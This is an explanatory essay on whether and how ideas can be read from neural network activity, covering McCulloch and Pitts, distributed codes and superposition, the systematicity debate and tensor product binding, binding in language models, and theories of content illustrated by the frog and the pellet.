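# Reading neural activity as ideas: how symbolic descriptions relate to patterns in a network, and how the link can be tested

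## Two ways of describing what goes on in a network

A neural network is a collection of simple elements that pass signals to one another. In a brain, the elements are nerve cells. In an artificial network, they are numbers in a computer's memory, each of which depends on other numbers. Suppose a network of either kind receives a photograph of a spaniel and responds with the word "dog". One observer might say that the network recognised a dog. Another might describe the same event by listing how active each element was at that moment: 0, 2.3, 0.4, 0, 1.1 and so on, perhaps for millions of entries. Could someone who had the activity levels and the wiring, but had never seen the photograph, work out which concepts the activity represented?

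### Units, patterns and directions

A unit is one nerve cell in a brain, or one node that holds a number in an artificial network. Artificial networks usually have their units in layers. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit in the layer before it by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the products. A simple rule then turns the sum into the unit's activity. One common rule replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives the desired answers.

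The activity levels of many units at one moment form an activity pattern. Written in a fixed order, the levels make a vector, a list of numbers that also gives the position of a point. With two units, the pattern (3, 1) is the point three steps across and one step up on graph paper. With a thousand units, the pattern is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same.

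A direction in this space is a fixed set of weights, one for each unit. A pattern's score, which measures how far it extends along the direction, is the sum of its activity levels, each multiplied by the unit's weight. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the pattern (3, 1) scores 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, while the pattern (1, 3) scores 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. If pictures of dogs regularly produced high scores and other pictures did not, the score could serve as a measure of "dog", even if neither unit alone had any special connection with dogs.

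One reason to look for concepts along directions is that a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up whatever lies along a direction in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of very small artificial networks, gives this as one argument that networks represent concepts as directions. It also cites networks that turn words into vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The paper treats the idea as a hypothesis, and the idea probably does not hold everywhere. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points to recent work on concepts whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

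### One neuron, one proposition

The first exact attempt to match ideas with nervous activity did not use directions. In the 1920s Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, imagined that mental life is built from the smallest possible events, which he called psychons. A psychon either happens or does not, and it amounts to a statement about its own cause. According to *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004), it occurred to McCulloch in 1929 that the impulses of nerve cells might be these events, since a nerve cell either fires or stays silent. He later worked out the idea with Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician. Their paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treated the firing of each neuron as a proposition, a statement that is either true or false.

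Their neurons are severe simplifications. Each one fires if enough excitatory signals arrive together and no inhibitory signal does. Signals take one time step to cross a connection, and the wiring never changes. Under these assumptions, small groups of neurons behave like the connecting words of logic. A neuron that needs two signals, and receives one from each of two others, computes "and" because it fires only if both of them fired. If its threshold is lowered to one signal, it computes "or". If one of the two connections is then made inhibitory, it computes "this one and not that one".

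McCulloch and Pitts built a slightly larger circuit to account for an illusion. Touch the skin briefly with something cold and the person feels heat; hold the cold object there and the person feels only cold. The circuit starts from two receptors in the skin, one for heat and one for cold, and ends in two neurons whose firing goes with the two sensations. It obeys two statements:

- Heat felt at time *t*: the heat receptor fired at *t* − 1, or the cold receptor fired at *t* − 3 and not at *t* − 2.
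- Cold felt at time *t*: the cold receptor fired at *t* − 2 and at *t* − 1.

A relay neuron repeats the cold receptor's signal one step late, so the circuit can compare the receptor's current state with its previous one. If the receptor fires only at step 0, then at step 1 the relay is active and the receptor is silent. This makes another neuron fire at step 2, which makes the heat neuron fire at step 3. If the receptor fires at steps 0 and 1, the relay and receptor are both active at step 1, and the cold neuron fires at step 2. The statements also imply that the heat neuron fires three steps after any cooling ends, however long it lasted, which the description of the illusion leaves out.

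Here ideas can in fact be derived from neural activity. McCulloch and Pitts proved that such statements can be written for every neuron in any network without loops, and that for any statement of a certain class, a network can be built that behaves as the statement describes. They drew a broad conclusion for psychology: "a psychon can be no less than the activity of a single neuron."

The network cannot be derived from the statement, though, because many differently wired networks satisfy the same statement. Past activity cannot be derived from present activity either, because when a neuron that computes "or" fires, nobody can tell from that which of its inputs was responsible. McCulloch and Pitts could use the words "heat" and "cold" only because they already knew what each receptor responded to. Someone with the wiring diagram alone would have obtained the same logical formulas without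 knowing what they were about. The theory rests on a drastic idealisation of neurons and on the assumption that a single impulse carries the content of a whole proposition, and Piccinini judges that hardly anyone today would accept either.

### Symbols without neurons, concepts without a neuron each

For some decades, the most influential account of thinking kept the logic but left out the nerve cells. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, stated it in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as containing physical patterns called symbols, which can be parts of larger structures called expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave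 in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, meaning that every generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

The lecture presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. The evidence came from programs that solved problems and from psychologists' models of people thinking aloud, and none of it concerned neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a brain must contain symbols in some physical form, but the hypothesis does not specify where in the brain's activity to look for them.

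In the 1980s, researchers called connectionists went back to modelling thought with networks of simple units, but they no longer matched each unit to one concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two kinds of code in *Distributed Representations*. In a local code, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many concepts. The three researchers expected readers to find the local code more natural, since a theorist can say what each unit stands for, and they set out to show its disadvantages.

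One disadvantage of a local code is that learning about one concept does not carry over to similar ones. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections of the chimpanzee unit change and the gorilla unit stays as it was. In a distributed code, chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, so the same learning also makes the network more inclined to expect gorillas to like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections apply to the part of the pattern that all apes share, and the liking for onions remains associated with the part specific to chimpanzees. A local code also makes it hard to add a new concept, because the network must find a spare unit with the right connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit is connected to six particular units is about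 one in a million. A distributed code can represent the new concept with a new pattern across existing units.

Hinton and colleagues also showed that individually imprecise units can together form a precise code. In such a code, each unit responds when a feature, such as an edge with a certain position and slant, falls within a broad range. If the ranges overlap, the set of active units identifies the feature much more precisely than any single unit does. For a feature with six independent properties, doubling the width of the ranges makes the code 32 times as accurate. The advantage disappears when many features are present at once, because each unit then responds to several of them and the pattern no longer distinguishes one combination from another.

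A network can use symbols without having a separate unit for each concept. Hinton and colleagues proposed distributed codes as a way to build symbolic schemes in networks, and Touretzky and Hinton built a working interpreter for if-then rules in which every symbol was a pattern over many units. Researchers long disputed whether such patterns can combine as words do in a sentence.

"Distributed" covers two arrangements, compositional and dense codes, that behave quite differently, as Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a red square by activity in two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have sixteen possible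 patterns, and it assigns these to the coloured shapes arbitrarily. The compositional code is easy to read because the same unit is active for every red shape. In the dense code, "red" generally has no such unit, and no weighted sum of the four units will pick out most of the colours or shapes.

### Three concepts in two units

A network can hold more concepts than it has units. The simplest example has two units and three concepts, say "dog", "car" and "cloud". Each concept has a direction of length 1, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. "Dog" is the pattern (1, 0), "car" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "cloud" is (−0.5, −0.87). (Activity in an artificial network can be negative; the equivalent in a brain might be firing below the usual rate.) When several concepts are active at once, their patterns add. We read the result by scoring the combined pattern along each of the three directions,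 using the method above.

| Active concepts | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "dog" score | "car" score | "cloud" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| dog, car and cloud | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With "dog" alone active, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The other two concepts are absent, but their scores are not zero because their directions are not at right angles to that of "dog". This is interference, and replacing negative scores with zero removes it. With "dog" and "car" both active, the same step leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right pair but at half strength.

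Setting negative scores to zero fails when one concept is much fainter than the other. A dog at strength 1 and a car at 0.4 give scores of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the car would be lost. Subtracting the lowest score from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives the exact strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0, as long as no more than two of the concepts are active.

When all three are equally active, the patterns cancel and the units have the same activity as for an empty scene, so no method of reading them can tell the two cases apart. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same three directions for red, green and blue light. White, the equal sum of the three, cannot be represented, and a dark red falls on the same point as a pinkish salmon colour that contains all three.

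Superposition means storing more concepts than there are units, as overlapping directions. It makes some units polysemantic, which means that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In the example, the second unit's activity rises for cars, falls for clouds and doesn't change for dogs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a real case, a unit in an image network that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies, and notes that neuroscientists usually call this "mixed selectivity". A network can also have polysemantic units when it has enough units to give each concept its own. If two concepts are stored in two units along directions at right angles to each other, but tilted 45 degrees from the units' axes, each unit responds to both concepts, even though the directions don't overlap and both concepts can be read out perfectly.

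Elhage and colleagues tested whether networks learn such arrangements through training. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version of the network without the final step that sets negative values to zero never stored more features than it had units. So superposition depends on features being rare and on the network having a way to discard small errors. The features were artificial, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much would carry over to ordinary-sized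 networks.

It is mathematically possible, at least under some conditions, to recover a set of active concepts from a network's activity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved in 2026 that if concepts are either on or off and their directions are spread as evenly as possible, a network with *d* units can recover any set of active concepts up to a size on the order of the square root of *d*. If recovery only has to work for nearly all randomly chosen sets, the limit rises to the order of *d* divided by the logarithm of the total number of concepts, under similar conditions on the directions.

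### Going along with, using, and having

Suppose an experimenter finds a direction along which activity patterns extend whenever the picture contains a dog. There are at least two weaker claims between this finding and the conclusion that the network has the idea of a dog.

The pattern may merely correlate with the presence of dogs, so that an outside observer can predict one from the other. This can happen even when the code doesn't represent the concept. Olah points out that in the local code with sixteen units, a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activity) could easily predict "red" by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and the other red shapes. Yet the code has units only for particular coloured shapes, not for red in general, and the network may never add those units up itself. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued many kinds of information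 that probes could extract from artificial networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers still have to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information.

The claim that the network uses the pattern as "dog" is a causal one. It requires that later units respond to the pattern and that the network's behaviour depend on it in a way that suits dogs. This is close to one of the two ways an expression can designate an object in Newell and Simon's definition, where the system, given the expression, can behave in ways that depend on the object. A correlation between pictures and activity, however strong, cannot establish the causal claim, because a pattern can track dogs faithfully without affecting anything downstream.

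It is a further question whether the network has the idea, and people disagree about what that requires. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature, and the bend turns on the heating, so the thermostat uses the bend as a sign of cold. Few people would say it has the idea of cold. It cannot combine cold with anything else, as a person does when thinking that the soup is cold and the plate is not. It is also unclear whether a thermostat beside an open window is misrepresenting the room's temperature or correctly registering the draught. The answer depends on what makes a state mean one thing rather than another. McCulloch and Pitts could skip these questions because they treated a neuron's firing as a proposition from the start, and a proposition is already about the world and either true or false.

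## Whether activity patterns can have the structure of sentences

Adding patterns together, as with the dog, the car and the cloud, records which concepts are active but not how they are related. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three concepts, so a network that only added their patterns would be in the same state for both. To express whole thoughts, activity patterns would also need to encode who loves whom.

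### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionist networks cannot do this unless somebody uses them to build a symbol system. They began with the difference between knowing a language and memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn one entry in a phrase book without learning any other. Native speakers are never like that: nobody knows how to say in English that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and their argument extends it from speech to thought:

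1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Symbols with parts explain why. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, whoever has the means for one has the means for the other.
3. In a connectionist network, whatever stands for a whole thought does not contain whatever stands for its parts. The two are connected only as cause and effect.
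4. So a network either lacks the parts and leaves systematicity unexplained, or it implements a symbol system. In the second case the symbol system is the theory of thought, and the network is a theory of the hardware.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a network has one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and the first excites the second. The network then moves from "A and B" to "A", as a reasoner should. But only the experimenter uses the labels, and swapping them would not change how the network behaves. The unit labelled "A and B" has no part that means "A". A symbol machine, by contrast, writes the expression "A and B" on a tape with "A" as one of its parts, and a single rule about expressions of that form covers every such inference. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that spreading the concept over many units does not solve the problem, because a pattern can have many units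 as parts without any of those parts having a meaning.

They also considered a network with ready-made units for "John as subject" and "Mary as object". Such a network can distinguish the two sentences about John and Mary. But if it has to represent both that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally, it activates the same units as it would for John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. More specific units, such as "subject of a loving of Mary", would remove the confusion, but the network would need about as many units as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The ready-made units also leave systematicity unexplained, since "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels.

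The first premise is hard to deny for adult speakers. For animals, Fodor and Pylyshyn offered little more than their doubt that anyone would find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse. The second step is incomplete, because shared parts guarantee systematicity only if the same parts fit both positions. A symbol system with separate lists of names for subjects and objects could express "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". So symbols explain systematicity only with a further assumption about grammar, and networks may need a similar one.

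### Binding names to roles

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) describes a method for representing a structured expression as a pattern of activity. The method treats a sentence as a set of roles, such as subject and object, each with a filler, such as John or Mary. It gives every filler and every role its own pattern, combines each filler's pattern with that of its role, and adds the results to form the pattern for the whole sentence.

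If John is the pattern (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The verb is left out because it is the same in both sentences. Now let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Binding a name to a role means multiplying every number in the name by every number in the role. The result, called the tensor product, is a grid with one row for each number in the name and one column for each number in the role. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of a grid.

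| Sentence | John in his role | Mary in her role | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1 0 / 2 0 | 0 3 / 0 1 | 1 3 / 2 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0 1 / 0 2 | 3 0 / 1 0 | 3 1 / 1 2 |

The sums differ, and we can recover each name from them. For the first sentence, taking the dot product of each row of the sum with the subject direction (1, 0) gives 1 and 2, which is the pattern for John. Using the object direction (0, 1) instead gives 3 and 1, the pattern for Mary.

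With these roles, each name occupies its own column. Smolensky wanted a more general scheme in which roles as well as names are spread over many units. Let the subject role be (0.6, 0.8) and the object role (0.8, −0.6), which are still at right angles. "John loves Mary" is now the grid 3 −1 / 2 1, and neither name appears in any row or column, but the same method recovers both. The dot products of the two rows with the subject role are 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 and 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, which gives John. With the object role they are 3 and 1, which gives Mary. Units in the next layer can compute these dot products directly.

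A network with this design that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John", because the same operations build both. However, exact recovery requires that no role's pattern be a weighted sum of the others, so the role patterns need at least as many units as there are roles. Smolensky also pointed out that some sets of expressions share so many bindings that their patterns cannot all be independent, whatever patterns the theorist chooses. For example, the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" have the same sum as the grids for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary", so Fodor and Pylyshyn's difficulty returns when a network represents two sentences at once by adding their grids.

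The solution is to treat a whole sentence as a filler and bind it to a further role, such as "first clause". A sentence in the example takes four numbers, so binding it to a clause role of two numbers takes eight. Each further level of nesting multiplies the count again, so a network of fixed size can represent deeply nested sentences only approximately.

### Whether recoverable parts do any work

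Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990) that the recovered names are not parts of the sentence in the required sense. They count one expression as a constituent of another only if it "is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede 1997, *Language of Thought*), meaning that it is physically present whenever the larger expression is. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" has also written "John", but a network with the grid 3 −1 / 2 1 has no units whose activity is (1, 2). Somebody can calculate John from the grid, but Fodor and McLaughlin argued that something that isn't there cannot cause anything, so the network's processes cannot be sensitive to it.

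They also objected that a grid can be taken apart in many ways. Taken apart with the plain roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid 3 −1 / 2 1 has the subject (3, 2) and the object (−1, 1), which are neither John nor Mary. Their other objection was that a network's designer can choose whether systematicity holds. The designer could wire a network to represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent "Mary loves John", but could just as easily make representing "John loves Mary" depend on a representation of *The Last of the Mohicans*.

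In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Marcello Guarini (1996) defends Smolensky on both points. He observes that a symbol machine, too, must be built to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces and not into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". He also argues that it is unfair to compare one specific kind of symbol system with networks in general. In a network designed for tensor products, the design determines which roles to use, and systematicity follows from it.

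This is a good defence of a theory whose author has chosen the roles, but it is less helpful to someone trying to read a network that nobody designed in this way. That person has to discover the roles, and the grid alone does not determine the sentence, because the wrong roles also produce an answer, as (3, 2) and (−1, 1) illustrate.

Smolensky conceded part of the charge about causes. As Guarini explains his position, the complete and exact account of what such a network does next refers to individual units, while a description in terms of names and roles is useful but incomplete. By contrast, a symbolic description of a working symbol machine would be complete, whatever the machine was made of. Smolensky concluded that his networks were not just hardware for a symbol system. In a later reply, he held that names and roles help explain what the network computes, even though the activities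 of its units are the causes.

The example suggests he may have conceded too much. Take a unit in the next layer that multiplies the first number in a row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. Its activity depends on the subject alone. Replacing Mary with Bill as the object may change all four numbers in the grid, but it doesn't change this unit's activity. Replacing John with Bill as the subject does change it, whenever the relevant number in Bill's pattern differs from John's. Fodor and McLaughlin could still say that the causes are the numbers in the grid and not John's pattern. But the disagreement would then be about whether a cause has to be a separate physical piece, which we can't settle by observing how a network behaves.

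Aydede points out that Fodor and McLaughlin's claim about causes is empirical. It is logically possible for a process to be sensitive to structure that is not laid out piece by piece, and they offered little support for the claim beyond asking how else it could work. The philosopher David Chalmers had already produced a possible counterexample. He compressed sentences into activity patterns and trained a second network to turn the pattern of an active sentence directly into that of its passive form, without extracting the words on the way. Hadley, a computer scientist, doubted that any existing connectionist system could meet the challenge if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were right.

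Aydede argues that a network with structured representations, and with processes sensitive to that structure, would have a language of thought, because none of the original arguments for such a language required its words to lie side by side. McLaughlin later defended the original dilemma in *Systematicity redux*, arguing that a network theory that implements a language of thought offers no alternative to one. This dispute matters less for reading ideas off activity, because the tensor product describes a way activity could have the structure of a sentence, whether or not it counts as an alternative to symbols.

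### Looking for bindings in trained networks

Smolensky's patterns were designed by hand. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces anything similar. They used recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and compress it into a single activity pattern. A second part of the network, the decoder, then produces an output from that pattern. In the simplest task, the network had to repeat a short sequence of digits.

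Once such a network had learned its task, the researchers built an imitation of its encodings. They described each sequence as a set of digits in roles, so that 2, 1, 7 became "2 in first place, 1 in second place, 7 in third place". They then adjusted the patterns for digits and roles until the summed tensor products matched the network's encodings as closely as possible, and gave the resulting imitation to the original decoder. If the decoder still produced the right digits, the imitation had captured the information the decoder needed.

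For networks that copied digits, the imitation was almost perfect, provided the researchers chose a suitable set of roles. For a network trained to sort digits, an imitation with no roles, a "bag" of digits, was enough, as one would expect when the original order makes no difference to the answer. For four networks trained on natural sentences, a bag of words accounted for most of what could be imitated, and roles improved the fit only slightly. So training can produce role binding, but apparently only when it helps with the task, and it did not help much with the language tasks of the time.

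*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes the form of imitation that applies a linear transformation, a matrix of adjustable weights plus a constant, to the sum of the tensor products. This is sensible because there is no reason to expect a trained network's units to form a grid. But if the digit patterns are independent of one another, and the role patterns are too, an unrestricted transformation can turn each combination of digit and role into any pattern. A perfect fit would then show that the network adds up one pattern for each digit in its place, but not that "7 in first place" has anything in common with "7 in third place". Fodor and Pylyshyn complained of the same lack in the ready-made units. To exclude the possibility that the patterns are unrelated, a researcher has to use fewer dimensions than there are digits or roles, or withhold some combinations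 during fitting and see whether the imitation predicts them.

Language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, now process sentences far better than the networks of 2018 did. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) takes their success as a reason to look for fillers and roles in them. Having a separate concept for every combination of a word and a grammatical position would require far too many concepts, yet the models process language very well.

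Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate activity pattern for each word and let the patterns exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Each pattern produces a query, a key and a value. The better one position's query matches another position's key, the more of that other position's value it receives. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets keys as roles, values as fillers, and the strength of the match as a graded form of binding. On this account, attention approximates exact binding only when the keys are nearly at right angles to one another and each query matches few of them. This is a proposal about what attention could do, and researchers can check whether a given model meets these conditions.

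Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt looked for bindings more directly in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2024). They gave models short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They found that the activity at "Alice" and at "France" contained matching components that marked the two as belonging together, and that "Bob" and "Thailand" shared a different pair. When they swapped the components at "Alice" and "Bob", the models tended to answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok.

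This is evidence that models use the bindings, which observation alone cannot show. It is not evidence for tensor products in particular, because the tags are added to the words' patterns rather than multiplied with them. If everything were summed into one pattern, the tags could not be matched to their words. Adding works here because a transformer keeps the words' patterns separate. A transformer therefore has a way to relate concepts that neither Smolensky nor his critics had in mind, though Fodor and Pylyshyn might well have called it a symbol system.

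### Beliefs stored in the same weights

So far this section has asked whether a pattern of activity can express a thought with parts. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon raised a different problem, which is that a network may give the right answers without containing anything that counts as a separate belief. Everyday explanations of behaviour assume that beliefs are separate and that particular beliefs cause particular actions. In one of their examples, a detective has two independent sets of beliefs, either of which would show that the butler is lying. The detective could have reached that conclusion from only one of the sets, so it makes sense to ask which one.

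"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" describes a small network with sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit. The input was a coded sentence such as "dogs have fur", and the output was high for true and low for false. After training on sixteen propositions, the network judged them all correctly and gave sensible answers to some new ones. A second network learned the same sixteen and a seventeenth, "fish have eggs".

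Each network stored all its propositions together across its whole set of weights, so no weight or group of weights separately stored "dogs have fur". Nearly all the weights took part in every answer, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that it therefore made no sense to ask which stored proposition had caused a given output. Both networks would count as believing that dogs have fur, but their weights differed throughout, and the philosophers could find no shared feature of the units and weights that might be this belief. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as common sense conceives of them do not exist.

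Truths stored in the same weights may not all contribute to each of the network's answers. Suppose a network stores two true sentences in two weights, with the codes (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Adding the codes gives the weights (0.2, 1.4), so both sentences have affected both weights. The network answers by taking the weighted sum of a sentence's code, and it gives 1, for true, in both cases. Subtracting the second code from the weights leaves (0.8, 0.6). The answer to the second sentence then falls to 0, but the answer to the first is still exactly 1, so the second sentence was contributing nothing to the first answer.

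Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in this way in 1994, offering a network as a concrete counterexample. But the separation in the two-weight example is perfect because the codes are at right angles. "Dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" would have overlapping codes, so deleting one would disturb the other. In realistic networks, beliefs are likely to be only partly separable.

Another reply is that Ramsey, Stich and Garon should have looked at activity instead of weights. A network's weights hold what it has learned and stay the same whichever question it is answering, while its activity changes with the question. Two networks with entirely different weights might produce similarly arranged patterns in their middle units, for instance with true sentences on one side and false ones on the other, and that arrangement could be what they have in common. The probes that researchers now train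 to find belief or truth in language models rely on something like this being true.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon had foreseen the reply and rejected it. They argued that activity lasts only a moment, whereas people still believe that dogs have fur while they are asleep. They also argued that if a belief is instead a standing tendency to produce a certain pattern, it is no longer a separate item that can act as a cause. Both points are fair for stored beliefs, but the detective's case concerns beliefs in use at the time, and a passing pattern of activity is a reasonable candidate for those. If so, a search through activity could find what someone is thinking now without finding everything they believe.

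The networks received the sentences as strings of ones and zeros. The same strings and answers could have stood for facts about sixteen motor parts, but both sides assumed that the networks' states were about dogs and fish.

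## What would make a pattern mean something

Only the experimenters' labels tied the networks of Ramsey, Stich and Garon to dogs and fish. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned against trusting such labels in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "understand" is "merely begging the question" (quoted in *danger of suggestive terminology*). He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed that it did some part of understanding. He called such flattering names "wishful mnemonics", according to an article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

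Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made the test more precise in *Truly Part of You* (2007). His version replaces every English name in a program with a random code, so that a statement linking happiness with states of mind becomes G1071(G1072, G1073). If nobody can then tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, all the meaning came from the names.

Trained networks do somewhat better on this test than the token for happiness in McDermott's example, which depended only on other tokens. If someone erased the label "dog" from a direction in an image network, another researcher could show the network more photographs and might well arrive at the same label, because the activity depends on the photographs.

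In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the lack of such a connection the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word is defined only by other Chinese words. Harnad proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to sensory input. A network could ground the names "horse" and "stripes" by learning which features of its input distinguish each. Anyone who had grounded both names could then understand "zebra" as a striped horse and recognise one on sight.

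Language models, which learn mostly from text, have revived the question of whether a system needs senses for its states to be about the world. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, leaves that question open but points out that even if a model's states are about the world, somebody still has to find out which features of the world they are about.

### The frog and the pellet

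A frog snaps at small dark objects that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet an experimenter flicks past it. In 1959 McCulloch and Pitts, with Jerome Lettvin and Humberto Maturana, described cells in the frog's eye that respond to such objects. Neurons in the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, also respond to moving dark spots and help produce the snap.

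Suppose one of these neurons fires at a pellet. The firing is an error if it means "fly" or "food", but correct if it means "small dark moving thing". Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that researchers still disagree about which meaning is right. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, raise the same problem for artificial networks, asking what makes a pattern represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Answers to this question are called theories of content, and there are four main kinds.

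According to causal and informational theories, a pattern's content is whatever the pattern reliably correlates with. A common measure of this correlation is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y.

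Suppose a fly is passing half the time and nothing is passing otherwise, and the neuron fires whenever something small, dark and moving is there. The uncertainty about flies is one bit, as with a coin toss, and knowing the neuron's state removes all of it, so the neuron carries one bit of information about flies. It also carries one bit about food and one bit about dark dots, because flies, food and dark dots always occur together in this pond.

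Now an experimenter replaces half of the flies with pellets. The neuron still carries one bit about dark dots, but only 0.31 bits about flies. The uncertainty about flies starts at 0.81 bits, and an average of 0.5 bits remains because a fly and a pellet are equally likely when the neuron fires. If the neuron means whatever it carries most information about, it means "dark dot", and it never fires in error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a neuron that seems to mean "fly" and to be wrong sometimes would, on this theory, mean "fly or pellet" and always be right. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, in Fred Dretske's strict sense of information, nothing can carry the information that a fly is there unless a fly is there, so error is impossible by definition.

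Jerry Fodor tried to repair the theory by proposing that the neuron means "fly" if pellets set it off only because flies do, and flies would still set it off if pellets did not. But flies and pellets both excite the frog's neuron because they are small, dark and moving, so neither link depends on the other. The repaired theory therefore also implies that the neuron means "dark dot".

Theories of biological function use a state's history to set the standard for its correctness. *What really lives in the swamp* summarises them as saying that a state is a representation because it has the right sort of selection history. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping blood, and a frog's neuron that fires at a pellet might still have the function of indicating food. But the frog's ancestors lived where small dark moving things generally were food, so the same history supports reading the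 neuron as indicating either one. Ruth Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. Snapping helped frogs only when it brought them food, so on her view the neuron means "food". Karen Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the signal. A frog's eyes can detect size, darkness and motion but not nourishment, so on her view the neuron means something like "small dark moving thing", and only a fault in the frog could make it fire wrongly.

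Donald Davidson's Swampman is a harder case for both of them. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a man. The copy walks and talks as he does, but it has no history, so on a strict version of the theory none of its brain states mean anything. Artificial networks do have a history, since training keeps the weights that improve performance. But Harding observes that language models are trained in several stages with different goals, which makes it unclear which task supplies the function, so she lets the researcher specify the task.

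A map represents a city because distances on paper correspond to distances between streets. Theories of structural resemblance propose that a set of activity patterns might represent things in the same way. The frog's optic tectum is laid out as a map, in which neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. This layout helps explain how activity can indicate where something is, but not what it is, because flies, pellets and dots can all occupy the same positions.

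According to a use theory, the meaning of neural activity depends on what the activity leads to. The frog aims its tongue at the object and swallows what it catches, which is consistent with the activity meaning "food". Baker and colleagues describe experiments in which frogs reportedly kept catching cardboard cutouts that had a worm's general shape and movement. This suggests that the frog uses only the features that the cutouts share with worms. The use theory can therefore also support either reading, depending on whether it starts from what triggers the behaviour or from what the behaviour is good for.

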